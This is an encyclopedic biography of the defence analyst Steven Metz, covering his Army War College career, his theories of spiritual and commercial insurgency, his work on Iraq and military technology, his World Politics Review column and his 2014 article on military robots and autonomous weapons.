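# Steven Metz: his career at the US Army War College, his writings on insurgency and strategy, and his World Politics Review column

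## Education, posts and advisory work

Steven Metz (born 1956) is an American analyst of strategy who writes mainly on insurgency, future war and American defence policy. He worked as a civilian at the US Army War College, the Army's school for senior officers, from 1993 to 2024, and spent most of that time in its research arm, the Strategic Studies Institute (SSI). He wrote *Iraq and the Evolution of American Strategy* (2008) and, from 2012 to 2019, a weekly column for World Politics Review, an online publication on international affairs. Since leaving the War College he has been an adjunct fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore.

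### Education and early teaching

Metz earned a BA in philosophy and an MA in international studies at the University of South Carolina, then a PhD in political science at Johns Hopkins University. The biographical sketch in his SSI study *Refining American Strategy in Africa* (2000) lists these degrees, as does the text of his RSIS staff profile. The header of that profile instead lists a BSc from the National University of Singapore, an MSc from MIT and a master's degree from the US Air Force's Air War College. This is almost certainly a clerical error, perhaps another fellow's entry. The header omits the doctorate, none of his other biographies mentions any of the three degrees it lists, and his connection with the Air War College was as a teacher.

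A smaller discrepancy concerns the subject of Metz's first degree. An author's note from his years at the Army Command and General Staff College lists both his BA and his MA as international studies, while later sketches list the BA as philosophy. Philosophy is probably right, since the early note looks abridged.

Metz took an early interest in Africa, and Political Science Quarterly published his article on American attitudes toward decolonization there in its fall 1984 issue. Before 1993, he taught at Towson State University and Virginia Tech, and then at military schools. At the Command and General Staff College in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which educates mid-career officers, he belonged to the Strategy Committee of the department that taught operations with other services and with allies. He also taught at the Air War College, the Air Force's school for senior officers.

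### The Strategic Studies Institute, 1993–2020

The Army War College, at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, prepares lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilian officials for the most senior jobs in defence. SSI is the college's research institute. Its civilian research professors work beside serving officers and write for the college's courses, for the leaders of the Army and the Department of Defense, and for the universities, think tanks, journalists and congressional staff who follow defence policy.

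Research professors mainly write monographs, which study a policy question and end with recommendations. *Refining American Strategy in Africa* is a typical example. Its 76 pages survey the states, regional bodies and rebel movements that shape security in sub-Saharan Africa, and recommend ways for the United States, particularly the Army, to work with African armed forces. Metz thanks a colleague, Dan Henk, as his mentor and frequent travelling companion in Africa. The Online Books Page, a library catalogue, lists two more SSI studies by Metz from the same year, one on the Pentagon's periodic review of its strategy and forces and the other on the information revolution and war, as well as a 2001 study on the Army in the Balkans. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, his research took him to 30 countries, including Iraq immediately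 after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government.

SSI authors publish under a disclaimer. The one in the Africa study attributes the views to the author and adds that they "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of the Army, the Defense Department or the government. Readers therefore cannot take Metz's recommendations as Army policy, even though the Army paid his salary and published the work. But his independence had limits. The study also carries a notice that it was cleared for public release, and SSI's interim director, Douglas Lovelace, wrote a foreword that commends the general approach and offers the study as a contribution to a debate. The Modern War Institute attaches a similar notice to its own articles, including Metz's *Not Your Grandfather's Counterinsurgency* (2021).

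The biographies seldom date Metz's posts at SSI, so their order here is approximate. An early SSI study lists him as associate research professor of national security affairs. He became a full research professor and held the Henry L. Stimson chair of military studies. He was chairman of the Regional Strategy and Planning Department by about 2007, judging from the Australian Army Research Centre's *Steven Metz*, a note to an article he drew from a monograph of that year. The Modern War Institute lists him as director of research while he was still writing his column, so he held that post sometime between 2012 and 2019. His last title at SSI was senior research professor.

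He also ran projects, and these had more specific customers than the monographs did:

- The Joint Strategic Landpower Task Force, where he was research director, dealt with landpower, the Army's term for what military forces on the ground can achieve.
- The Future of American Strategy Project was for the Army staff office in charge of operations and plans. RSIS calls him its director, the Modern War Institute its co-director.
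- The Army Iraq Stabilization Strategic Assessment examined the effort to stabilise Iraq, with Metz as project director.
- The Future Landpower Environment Project looked at the conditions in which ground forces would have to operate. SSI ran it with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction.

Metz organised a series of symposia on security transformation for Harvard and the War College with John White, a former deputy secretary of defense, and John Deutch, a former director of central intelligence.

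### The professorship and later affiliations

In 2020 Metz left SSI to become professor of national security and strategy elsewhere in the War College, a post he held until 2024. According to RSIS, he directed the college's Warfighting Culture Project in those years and was academic director of the National Security Seminar, an annual event where civilian guests discuss policy with students. He was a contributing editor of *Parameters*, the War College's journal, a role also listed in *About Steven Metz*, his profile on bepress, a site for academic authors.

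Metz held outside affiliations alongside his Army job. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that advocates restraint in the use of American military power, listed him as a nonresident fellow while he was still at SSI, and Small Wars Journal's *Steven Metz* shows that he kept the fellowship after he became a professor. RSIS described him as an adjunct scholar at the Modern War Institute, while Small Wars Journal described him as a nonresident fellow there. Such posts are normally part-time and are weak evidence of what a person believes, but the Quincy fellowship does show that an Army employee could hold one at an institute so critical of American military intervention.

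RSIS now describes both affiliations as past. As of June 2026, it listed Metz as an adjunct fellow in its Military Studies Programme and said he was writing a book about the future of insurgency.

The biographies differ widely on how much he has published. The count is "more than seventy" articles, essays and chapters in the 2000 sketch, more than 100 publications in the Modern War Institute and World Politics Review biographies, several hundred in the Quincy Institute's, and more than four hundred in RSIS's. None of the biographies explains its count, but the figures need not conflict, because they come from different years and a weekly column that ran for seven years would alone add about 350 pieces. If the column accounts for the difference, the largest figure is mostly journalism and includes far fewer monographs, journal articles and book chapters.

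### Advisory work

RSIS has the fullest list of Metz's advisory roles. He sat on the Central Intelligence Agency's external advisory panel for its Iraq Working Group and on a "blue ribbon" panel of outside experts in the secretary of defense's review of close combat capabilities. He also served on a senior panel on how special forces and conventional forces depend on each other, and on the board of advisers for the Army's history of the Iraq War. He belonged to the Insurgency Board at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department.

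Metz joined an Atlantic Council task force on defence austerity, another on defence reform at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and a third at the Lexington Institute that graded the government on homeland security. He also advised the American Enterprise Institute's defence review and, according to the 2000 sketch, unnamed political organisations and campaigns.

The list shows that officials and think tanks with different political leanings valued Metz's knowledge over many years, and that he had access to them. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because a panel usually reports as a group and the biographies do not record what he advised or whether anybody acted on it. The number of biographies adds little, since they repeat one another almost word for word, which suggests that most come from a single text, probably his own.

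### The House hearing of October 1997

Metz had testified in both the Senate and the House by February 2000, according to the sketch of that date. He testified before the House Subcommittee on Africa on 8 October 1997, and the transcript is in the House Committee on International Relations' *The Africa Crisis Response Initiative* (1998).

The initiative was a Clinton administration programme to train African battalions for peacekeeping. American special forces had just finished 60-day courses in Senegal and Uganda and were starting in Malawi. The chairman, Edward Royce, introduced Metz as one of two "private witnesses". Although Metz worked for the Army and had brought an Army colonel, Henk, with him, the term fits the disclaimer because he was there to give his own opinion.

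Metz supported the programme but spoke mostly about its limits. He told the members that it was cheap and would make the trained units better peacekeepers, but would not by itself end Africa's reliance on outsiders. He wanted it to be the first step in a longer effort, after which Africa would need foreign help only in the most complex or dire emergencies. Congress would have to supply steady support, the State Department would help Africans build political bodies that could prevent violence, and the Defense Department would train armed forces to plan and lead operations. Africans would have the largest role, and the United States could support the change but not direct it.

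At the hearing, Representative Tom Campbell asked whether these troops could have stopped the genocide in Rwanda. Vincent Kern of the Defense Department answered that the training so far covered only missions with some sort of ceasefire in place. David Davis of George Mason University, the other private witness, feared that the programme would produce soldiers but not the means to control an operation.

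Metz's prepared remarks were more specific than his spoken ones. *Steven Metz testifies before House Afr. Subc* (Fisher-Thompson, 1997), a report for the US Information Agency, describes two proposals from the prepared remarks. Metz asked for regular, modest funding instead of a large sum one year and a cut the next. He also asked Congress to consider lifting its ban on using security assistance money to train police, because few African police forces were ready for peacekeeping. Metz and Henk then turned their testimony into an SSI study.

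The hearing is limited evidence of Metz's influence. The administration had designed the programme, and revised it after African and European objections, before he spoke, so his general support cannot have shaped it. The police proposal would be a better test because it required Congress to change a rule, but crediting Metz would take evidence that legislators made the change and did so on his advice. The hearing does show how close the analysts and the officials were. Marshall McCallie, who ran the initiative for the State Department, testified that same afternoon, and Metz thanks him in the 2000 study for suggestions on his drafts.

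### Insurgency, counterinsurgency and people's war

Most of Metz's work concerns insurgency. In his later writings, he uses the word for a strategy that a weak organisation adopts when it cannot defeat a power structure through politics or conventional war. The organisation uses violence over a long period and tries to survive while its opponent loses strength, support or patience. Terrorism is one method insurgents may use; others include ambushes and propaganda. A coup differs from an insurgency because its plotters hope to take power in a day or two.

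Counterinsurgency is what a state and its allies do to contain or defeat an insurgency. It includes fighting, policing, intelligence, political reform and attempts to win over the population. For the United States it has usually meant helping another government against its rebels, so success depends heavily on an ally Washington does not control.

People's war is the best-known model of insurgency, and comes from Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese Communists to power in 1949. In the first of three stages, the rebels avoid big battles and organise support, mostly in the countryside. Next they wear the government down with guerrilla attacks while they build a rival state with its own taxes, courts and officials. In the last stage, once the balance of strength has shifted in their favour, they form regular units and defeat the government's army in open battle. Rebels can fall back to an earlier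 stage if they move too soon.

Real movements often match only part of this. In the 2000 study, Metz describes two large African rebel groups, UNITA in Angola and the Sudan People's Liberation Army, that ran territory, funded themselves through smuggling and "taxes" on multinational companies, and conducted a kind of diplomacy abroad. That resembles Mao's rival state. But Metz thought most of the continent's rebel movements competed with the government for wealth and power, and used regional, ethnic or religious differences to gather a following.

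## Studies of insurgency, military technology and Iraq, 1993–2011

### New forms of insurgency

When Metz joined SSI in 1993, American doctrine on insurgency still dealt mainly with people's war. In *The Future of Insurgency* (1993), he argued that this model was becoming obsolete but that insurgency would last, because frustration was growing in much of the Third World and the superpowers no longer restrained local conflicts. He wanted the Army to think about new forms of insurgency before it had to fight them.

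In *Counterinsurgency* (1995), Metz explained why people's war had once been so successful. Most Third World governments had little legitimacy and a weak hold on the countryside, and Maoist rebels turned peasants' local grievances into a national movement. The Soviet Union, China and their allies supplied training, weapons and sanctuary. Governments also took time to work out how to counter the method, partly because it was new. By the 1990s most of the outside support had gone, and the United States had a fairly effective response.

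Events have mostly supported Metz, although "obsolete" was too strong. Robert Bunker, a security scholar, even calls the Maoist form defunct in his SSI study *Old and New Insurgency Forms* (2016). But Maoists in Nepal began a people's war in 1996 and were strong enough to enter the government when it ended ten years later.

Metz expected two forms of insurgency, which he called spiritual and commercial, to dominate after the Cold War. He distinguished them by what their followers wanted.

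Spiritual insurgency descended from the revolutionary movements of the Cold War. Modernisation was disrupting people's lives, and their governments could not give them a sense of meaning. A movement that promised justice and a purpose could recruit these people, often through religion. They would join to find meaning and see injustice punished, even though the movement's leaders would want power. Metz thought violence itself might satisfy some followers. He cited Frantz Fanon, the anticolonial writer who held that violence could free oppressed people psychologically, and he compared the excitement of violence to an addictive drug.

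Metz expected commercial insurgency to attract people who measured their worth by what they owned. Crime was the quickest way to get rich, he argued, and people who felt no attachment to their society's values had few moral reasons to avoid it. He counted a drug gang as an insurgency only if its crime was widespread and sustained, had some political side, and threatened the security of the state, which was most likely in remote areas that the government barely controlled. In 1995 he added that such groups would seldom want to govern, but would use violence to weaken a government that did not leave them alone.

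The psychological part of this theory is hard to test because a search for meaning is hard to measure. The regional forecasts are easier to check. Metz expected commercial insurgency mainly in Latin America, which looks like a good forecast given Mexico's drug war since then. He expected spiritual insurgency in the Middle East, where armed Islamist movements have since fought several wars. For sub-Saharan Africa, he predicted that the spiritual form would come first and the commercial form perhaps later. His 2000 study of Africa counts against that order, since by then he thought most of the continent's rebels were competing for wealth and power.

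### The link to "criminal insurgency"

The 1993 study is now best known as a forerunner of the idea of criminal insurgency. John Sullivan, a lieutenant in the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, introduced that term in 2008 to describe Mexican cartels and Central American gangs. Sullivan (2010) wrote in *Criminal Insurgency in the Americas* that such groups were fighting to free themselves from state influence, which is close to what Metz had described.

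According to Small Wars Journal's *Breaking Illicit Rice Bowls* (2012), Sullivan created the concept by expanding on Metz's ideas. Small Wars Journal's *El Centro Annotated Subject Bibliography* (2026) describes commercial insurgency as the concept's basis and inspiration. In *Not Your Grandfather's Insurgency* (2014), Bunker called the 1993 study "prophetic".

This support is not fully independent. Bunker has written with Sullivan, and they set up El Centro, the Small Wars Journal programme behind the bibliography. Bunker was also an adjunct professor at SSI while Metz was its director of research. But people who worked with Sullivan should know where he got the idea, so he probably did take his starting point from Metz. Sullivan supplied the name and a scale of four levels, which runs from gangs that dominate a neighbourhood to the collapse of the state. The bibliography also credits two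 other analysts with Army links, Ralph Peters and Max Manwaring, with noticing similar behaviour before 2008.

Small Wars Journal lists one critic of the idea, Esteban Arratia Sandoval, who argued in 2015 that Mexican organised crime is not insurgency because the cartels still want profit and do not want to change the political system. Metz had tried to deal with this problem in 1995 by requiring a political component, but he allowed that for some members politics might be only a "rhetorical veneer". This makes it hard to separate insurgency from crime in practice. The distinction matters because a government is more likely to send soldiers against groups it considers insurgents, and to rely on police and courts against those it considers criminals.

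### Technology and conflict short of war

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait quickly and with few losses. Many defence analysts saw this as the start of a revolution in military affairs, in which information technology, combined with new doctrine and organisation, would transform warfare. In *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War* (1994), Metz and James Kievit, an Army lieutenant colonel and analyst at SSI, considered whether the same technology would help against terrorism, insurgency and drug trafficking, and in peace enforcement.

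They concluded that it would help a little. The new systems were good at finding targets from a distance and hitting them precisely, which suits a war against tanks, headquarters and supply lines. Insurgents offer few such targets, and politics and public opinion usually decide the outcome. The authors therefore expected large gains only in raids and similar attacks, which are conventional operations on a small scale. Elsewhere they saw more limited uses:

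- To evacuate civilians, the government could give Americans abroad an electronic locator like the bracelets that some offenders wear, and might eventually implant it under the skin. Drones could scout the escape routes.
- Against terrorists, better sensors and robotic guards could protect buildings.
- Against drug traffickers, officials could watch the computer networks of offshore banks and empty suspicious accounts. Tiny robots could search ships and airliners.
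- In peace operations, robotic patrols could hold a strip of land between two armies and so reduce the peacekeepers' casualties.
- In counterinsurgency, simulators could train an ally's troops, and long-range weapons could cut off the rebels' outside supplies without an American presence in the country.

Metz and Kievit also expected opponents to adapt. An insurgent group would only have to make involvement unacceptable to Congress and the American public, which it could do without matching American technology. It could kill Americans, sabotage computer networks, hire public relations firms or undermine the local government on which the United States depended. It could also replace radios and telephones with written messages. They thought that Saddam Hussein's centralised army was a perfect opponent for a high-technology force, and that future insurgents would not be "so stupid". The Iraq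 War bore this out. American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents who used homemade bombs and attacked the new Iraqi police.

American values were another limit. One proposal at the time was to use high-energy radio weapons to disable the electronics of drug smugglers' aircraft. The attraction was that the government could deny responsibility. But traffickers would soon work out why their planes were crashing, so the denial could only be meant for the American public, who would see the practice as execution without trial. The implanted locator raised similar problems, because travellers could not be sure that the government switched it on only when they were abroad. Metz and Kievit concluded that a military revolution in this field might first require an ethical and political one.

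### The invented history

They explored what such a revolution would involve by writing a fictional history from the viewpoint of 2010. They presented it as a possibility, "not a prediction and certainly not a preference".

In the story, terrorist attacks, failed peacekeeping missions and the collapse of allied governments in the mid-1990s convince a few politicians, officers and experts that the United States needs a completely new approach. They win over the president elected in 2000, a former entrepreneur whose business was computer systems for shaping people's perceptions. Two new agencies, one to prevent conflict and one to contain it, replace the Defense Department, the State Department, the CIA and other bodies.

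The reformers then decide that traditional American ethics are an obstacle. They run a campaign of persuasion at home until people care less about privacy and national sovereignty, and the law soon changes to match. Fear of crime has already caused much of this shift in attitudes. The government stops distinguishing foreign threats from domestic ones, reconsiders its ban on manipulating people's minds, and attacks possible enemies before they can act.

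The reformers' greatest success in the scenario is a secret operation in Cuba in 2005. Fidel Castro has fallen, and former members of his security forces are rebelling against a corrupt elected government. American officials route all of Cuba's electronic communications through Fort Meade, where they can read and alter them. They search a database for possible rebel supporters around the world and use computer simulations of each person's personality to plan propaganda. They deceive sympathisers with a computer-generated rebel leader, and fake broadcasts, which people would now call deepfakes, to show rebel leaders as disoriented and psychotic. American forces put long-lasting sedatives in the food supply and spread more by cruise missile. They also bomb neutral targets and have the computer-generated leaders claim responsibility, and the rebellion fades.

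By 2010 the advantages are disappearing. Enemies have found simple ways to kill Americans, and an attack on St. Louis has left damage that will take decades to repair. Drugs developed for use abroad have reached American schools and workplaces. People within the security services no longer feel bound by the traditional rules on soldiers in politics, and have founded a party that intimidates the established ones.

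The story shows how each step could look like a sensible answer to a real problem, though it is not evidence that any of these events were likely. Outside the story, Metz and Kievit warned that the country might reach a similar point without choosing to, through many small changes that each seemed harmless.

### What the authors recommended

The recommendations are much more modest than the scenario and mostly call for research and debate. Metz and Kievit wanted a general theory of military revolutions, because analysts disagreed about what counted as one and whether anyone could start one deliberately. They wanted an open debate on ethics in which the military took part but did not decide alone. They also asked whether the armed services should still be divided by land, sea and air, and how the Army should train officers in technology. They accepted that Americans might decide the project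 was not worth its costs and risks.

One recommendation is hard to reconcile with the scenario. The authors proposed research on using advanced artificial intelligence and information systems to influence opinion and to build or sometimes reduce public support. Because beliefs and perceptions usually decide these conflicts, they considered psychological technology much more important than better weapons and thought success depended on it. They also suggested using such tools first in operations like humanitarian relief, to test whether the tools were politically acceptable.

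These are milder versions of the tools that go wrong in the story. The recommendation is easier to defend as a statement of what the United States will need if it wants a revolution in this field. But a trial in relief work, meant to find out what the public will accept, looks much like the gradual change the authors had warned about.

In *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs* (1995), Metz and Kievit found that analysts had defined and described military revolutions at length but had offered little theory and few policy choices. They warned that the new technology might not work against the most likely or most dangerous enemies, might encourage the United States to rely too much on force, and might cause problems with allies. They still thought the reasons for pursuing it were stronger, partly because the United States might otherwise fall behind.

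They insisted that strategy should decide what the Army bought. Long-range precision weapons made sense against a conventional regional power. Against insurgents and other non-state enemies, the Army might need small, flexible units, with Special Forces as its only combat troops. "High-tech policemen" and scientists would then do the most important work, with ordinary soldiers supporting them.

### Asymmetry and psychological precision

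The 1994 study had already predicted "asymmetrical countermeasures" against American public support. In 2001 Metz and Douglas Johnson, an SSI colleague, wrote a study of asymmetry, which they defined broadly as acting, organising and thinking differently from an opponent to gain an advantage or exploit a weakness. The difference could be in technology, methods, will or patience. An insurgent group that can accept heavy losses for ten years has an advantage over a richer opponent whose voters want the troops home in three. Metz also wrote about ethical asymmetry, where one side accepts methods that the other forbids itself.

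On this definition the United States also uses asymmetry, for instance when it bombs an enemy that has no air force. This corrects the common view of asymmetry as a tactic of the weak. But since opponents are never identical, the term covers nearly every war and does little to distinguish one kind of conflict from another.

Metz's idea of psychological precision follows from the same emphasis on will. Armies usually call a strike precise if it hits the target and little else. Metz wanted them to plan operations around the psychological effect on the enemy and on others watching. By this standard, a bomb that destroys the right house can still fail if it turns the neighbourhood against the government. This effect is hard to measure, because a commander can see physical damage within minutes but may never learn how the strike changed local opinion. The New York Times discussed the idea in its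 "Year in Ideas" for 2001.

Metz applied this thinking to equipment as well. Counterinsurgency needs many people to guard, patrol and gather information, and he thought technology could replace some of them. He did not think the Army could simply borrow what it had bought for conventional war. It needed technology designed for counterinsurgency, based on robots (some very small), nonlethal weapons and psychological tools. All three appear in the 1994 study, along with the main objections to them. Robots could reduce American casualties and nonlethal weapons could spare civilians, but neither would make a corrupt ally legitimate.

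### Counterinsurgency before Iraq

In a 1995 study, Metz compared American skill at counterinsurgency to a phoenix because it repeatedly died and came back. The Eisenhower administration neglected the subject, but Kennedy built up training centres and Special Forces for it. Interest faded after Vietnam and returned when Reagan decided to support El Salvador's government against leftist guerrillas. In early 1995 Metz saw no pressing reason for the United States to fight insurgents, but he expected such a reason to return. He asked the Army to keep studying the subject so that it would not have to start again.

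American officers admired El Salvador as a model, and Metz considered it a qualified success. The United States sent advisers and money but no combat troops. The Salvadoran armed forces grew from 10,000 soldiers to 56,000, elections became cleaner, and the guerrillas made peace in 1992. But American aid came to nearly $6 billion, or about $1 million a day for a country of 5.2 million people.

Washington also had to push Salvadoran leaders into reforms they strongly opposed, and did so mainly by threatening to stop the aid. The army's human rights record improved substantially only after Vice President George H. W. Bush delivered such a warning in 1983. Metz quotes the analyst Benjamin Schwarz, who argued that an ally will believe the threat only if the United States has little at stake, so the method works best "in situations that matter least".

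He recommended that the United States choose its cases carefully, work with other countries and keep to supporting roles. He also described an emerging type of insurgency against foreign forces trying to stabilise a failed state. Such insurgents would appeal to nationalism, and would need only to cause disorder and casualties until the public in the foreign countries gave up. His example was Somalia, but the description fits Iraq after 2003 well. There the United States ignored most of his advice, having few major partners and doing much of the fighting itself.

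### Why the United States misjudged Iraq

In a 2004 SSI report, Metz and Raymond Millen distinguished national from liberation insurgencies. Rebels in a national insurgency fight their own government over issues such as class or ideology, while those in a liberation insurgency fight rulers they see as foreign occupiers. American doctrine came from experience with national insurgencies, where better government can win people over. It needed changes for liberation insurgencies, because the foreign presence is itself a grievance and more troops can make it worse.

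*Learning from Iraq* (2007) describes how the US Army, unprepared for counterinsurgency, had to relearn it during the war. In *Rethinking Insurgency*, from the same year, Metz argued that it had relearned the wrong kind of counterinsurgency. According to the US Army War College's summary, the military lost interest in insurgency after the Cold War and returned to it after 2001, but then studied the nationalistic insurgencies of the Cold War and neglected the more complex conflicts that followed. Metz compared these newer conflicts to a violent market in which many groups compete and some profit from the fighting, so they have little reason to end it. This view builds on his 1993 idea of commercial insurgency. It also changes the aim of counterinsurgency, because a long war may do more harm than a rebel victory.

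Metz also questioned what he called the orthodox conceptualization of insurgency, which takes the Western state as its model and assumes that people support whichever side gives them better services and a fairer government. He doubted that the American approach could work outside countries with Western or Western-derived cultures. El Salvador and the failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan fit that claim. Britain's success in Malaya is a partial exception, but Britain governed Malaya, so it did not have to persuade an independent ally to reform.

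The change of strategy in 2007 is harder to reconcile with Metz's argument. President George W. Bush sent about 30,000 more troops, and commanders gave priority to protecting the population, an idea taken largely from the older doctrine. Violence then fell sharply, which suggests the Cold War lessons were more useful than Metz allowed. But many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda by then, and scholars still disagree about how much each factor contributed.

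In *Iraq and the Evolution of American Strategy* (2008), Metz treated the war as part of a conflict that had shaped American strategy since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 2010 he published two SSI studies of decision-making, one on the choice to remove Saddam Hussein by force and the other on the 2007 shift in strategy.

### The "Metz threshold"

The Metz threshold is a rule of thumb for how long a country has to learn to fight insurgents abroad. The country usually performs badly at first and must improve to an acceptable level before political patience at home runs out, which for the United States has historically taken about three years. The usual source for the term is a briefing that David Kilcullen, an Australian counterinsurgency specialist, gave in May 2008 to RAND's Insurgency Board, on which Metz sat.

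The three-year figure fits the two best-known cases. American combat units arrived in Vietnam in 1965, and public support had badly weakened by 1968. In Iraq, voters punished Bush's party in the elections of November 2006, over three and a half years after the invasion. But two wars are a small sample, and in both the troops stayed for years afterwards. Bush even sent more soldiers to Iraq. Three years is therefore a better estimate of when a war becomes a political burden than of when it ends. It also seems to apply mainly to wars with many American casualties, since the United States supported El Salvador's government for more than a decade.

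## The World Politics Review column and the writing on military robots, 2012–2019

Metz wrote a column for World Politics Review from 2012 to 2019. For at least the first two years, it was called "Strategic Horizons" and came out every Wednesday. He had already used that title for a 1997 SSI study on what different possible futures would mean for the armed forces.

World Politics Review sells subscriptions, so most of its readers probably follow international affairs for a living. The column also reached other readers through Small Wars Journal, which linked to it for a largely military readership, and through Roilo Golez, a former national security adviser in the Philippines, who copied one instalment onto a personal blog. Metz also drew on the column in his Army work. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Strategic Landpower Task Force Research Report*, from the task force whose research he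 directed, cites a Metz piece of 19 December 2012, almost certainly a column, to support the point that people everywhere can now watch military operations nearly as they happen.

Metz often returned to a few subjects, including counterinsurgency. In *Debating the Shape of Tomorrow's U.S. Military* (2012), he looked ahead to the presidential debate on defence and doubted that Barack Obama or Mitt Romney would offer a broad vision of strategy. *To Make Its Case, U.S. Army Must Look to the Future* addressed the dispute over whether the United States still needed a large active-duty Army after Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Is the Afghanistan Debate the Beginning of the End for U.S. Counterinsurgency?* (2017), he described the argument over Afghanistan as the start of a deeper reconsideration of counterinsurgency as a whole.

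### How the columns argue

Metz liked to begin with a change in the world, work out what kind of force it required, and compare that with the force the Pentagon was buying. In a 2014 interview with War on the Rocks, *Five Questions with Steven Metz on U.S. Landpower*, he recommended the same approach for wargames. He said players should face a difficult future opponent and design a force to meet it, so that planners could see how far the planned force fell short.

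In *The U.S. Military Can't Ignore the Deep Future* (2013), Metz argues that people are more closely connected, change is faster, and societies and organisations are more complex, so small groups can find money, recruits and technology almost anywhere. He adds that very large, expensive weapons take more and more effort to protect and are hard to adapt. He concludes that the "small and the many" will increasingly dominate war, and criticises the Pentagon for spending billions on a few F-35 fighters and carrier groups designed to fight other states.

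The war in Ukraine partly supports Metz's view, since cheap drones in huge numbers have destroyed tanks and ships that cost far more. But he also thought wars between conventional state forces were becoming rare or even obsolete, and Russia's invasion in 2022 began the largest war between states in Europe since 1945.

In *To Build Future Military, U.S. First Needs Strategic Vision* (2013), Metz argues that the obstacle to building the future military is political. He accepts General H. R. McMaster's warning that easy, high-technology victories are a "pipe dream", but replies that the Army cannot work out what to buy from that warning. The choice depends on what Americans want their forces to do. Civilian leaders had not decided this, so officers could only guess whether to prepare for China, Iran, insurgencies, cyberwar or "a clash of robots".

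A year later, *U.S. Must Rethink Unsustainable Counterterrorism Strategy* (2014) applied some of the same ideas to terrorism. The Bush administration had relied on local governments to eradicate terrorists with American help, and Obama had largely kept that approach. Metz argued that these governments cared more about staying in power than about American security, and that voters would not tolerate endless operations abroad. He wanted the United States to choose its partners more carefully, accept that it could not eliminate extremism, and stop looking for a troop level small enough to satisfy Congress but large enough to win.

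Later events in Afghanistan supported his judgement of the partners. He saw no sign that the Afghan forces would ever defeat the Taliban, and those forces collapsed in 2021. His description of the enemy was weaker. He wrote that transnational guerrillas no longer had an identifiable base area only weeks after the Islamic State had taken Mosul and declared a caliphate.

Metz himself described the Islamic State very differently in *How Insurgents Could Beat the United States* (2017). He presented the caliphate as an attempt at Mao's people's war that nearly succeeded, until help from Iran, the United States and others saved Iraq. The column begins with Saddam Hussein's defeats, from which America's enemies learned to avoid conventional battle. Russia and Iran turned to proxies and provocations too small to bring in American forces. Al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State lacked the resources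 for that and had to rely on insurgency, but Metz wrote that "they've been doing it wrong". The Taliban are the obvious problem for this judgement, since they took Kabul four years later with an insurgency that outlasted America's willingness to fight.

In *Why America Will Face Even Deadlier Insurgents in the Future* (2019), Metz again described the cycle he had compared to a phoenix in 1995. He argued that Washington keeps returning to counterinsurgency because it decides that an ally's defeat would be worse, or that it can keep its own part small. He expected this to happen again against a different kind of insurgent.

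### The 2014 article on robots

In a 2000 essay, Metz imagined "killer robots the size of a grain of sand" hunting down future Saddam Husseins. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* quotes the essay as an example of the period's enthusiasm for American military technology. In January 2014, Metz told War on the Rocks that a revolution in military affairs driven by robotics had begun, and that the Army should give priority to buying and testing robots.

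He made the case at greater length in *The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming*, an SSI article published in December 2014. It opens with a pattern Metz sees in past military revolutions. Armies first use a new technology to do an old job better, and the revolution comes later, when someone devises new methods and kinds of unit for it. European armies used early firearms to strengthen formations of pikemen. Tanks in the First World War served as moving pillboxes for the infantry, aircraft scouted as cavalry had done, and the first atomic bombs did the work of a large conventional raid.

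The pattern is a useful warning against judging a weapon by its first uses, but it is weaker as a forecast because Metz chose technologies that became important. Military airships also began as a new way to scout and bomb, and no revolution followed. Metz allowed for dead ends, "the Maginot Line of robots", but he was sure that the revolution would happen.

He thought robots might ease two problems for the Army:

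- **Staying in a country for a long time.** The Army needed to cover a wide area with a force that was cheap to maintain and too small to provoke the local population.
- **Surviving on a battlefield full of sensors and precision weapons.** Here Metz quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Machines without crews can take more risks and cost less, so an army can afford many more of them and accept losses.

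The second argument is stronger. The first assumes that people resent foreign soldiers more than foreign machines. Metz's 2004 report with Raymond Millen on liberation insurgencies gives a reason to doubt this, because a robot that watches a neighbourhood day and night is still a foreign presence, and residents cannot complain to it or get to know it.

### The mix of humans and robots

Most of the article consists of questions for the people who would plan this revolution, such as how many humans a unit needs. Metz expected units to need few in long counterinsurgency and peacekeeping missions, where robots could watch more ground and fewer Americans would be exposed to insurgent attacks. Robots could also do most of the work of delivering supplies and aid. In an assault on a defended position, or in an area contaminated by nuclear weapons or disease, there might be no humans present.

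The mix could also change during an operation. Metz gives the example of a force sent to stabilise a country:

1. Mostly robots enter first and suppress armed opposition.
2. Mostly humans take over, to build relationships and confidence among the population.
3. Mostly or only robots stay for months or years, to keep watch over the area while making the American force less visible.

Metz asks how a commander would know when to change the mix of robots and people, but does not answer the question. If the commander sends in people once attacks have stayed low for a month, insurgents who understand the rule can hide during the first phase, when they could destroy only machines, and attack in the second, when they can kill Americans. If the commander then brings the robots back, the work of winning local people's confidence stops. The final change has a similar problem, because local people give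 information to someone they trust, and that person leaves just as the long period of surveillance begins. The plan therefore works best where the opposition is already weak, or where a capable local government can supply the people.

### Autonomy and the comparison with mines

Metz then asks how much robots should decide for themselves. He notes that science fiction has made everyone familiar with robots that turn on their creators, and that this often leads people to insist on a human in the loop, a person who must approve each use of deadly force. He answers this demand on other grounds, without considering whether machines could turn on their makers or how an army would prevent it.

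His main reply is that armies gave up the principle long ago. For a century, mines, booby traps and improvised bombs have in effect made "kill" decisions by design, with no person approving the particular death. He adds that some decisions will have to be made too quickly for a human, especially when robots fight robots. He therefore expects part of the revolution to be writing algorithms that determine when a robot may use force on its own. These could be more or less strict depending on the mission, the surroundings, the enemy and political guidance.

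Metz is right about how mines work, but they are an awkward precedent for his argument because more than 160 states have joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. The treaty does not prohibit similar devices that a soldier detonates on command, so whether a device is banned depends on the human decision that Metz considered already lost. The United States never joined, but in September 2014, three months before his article, the Obama administration said it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. A critic could accept Metz's comparison and conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons as well.

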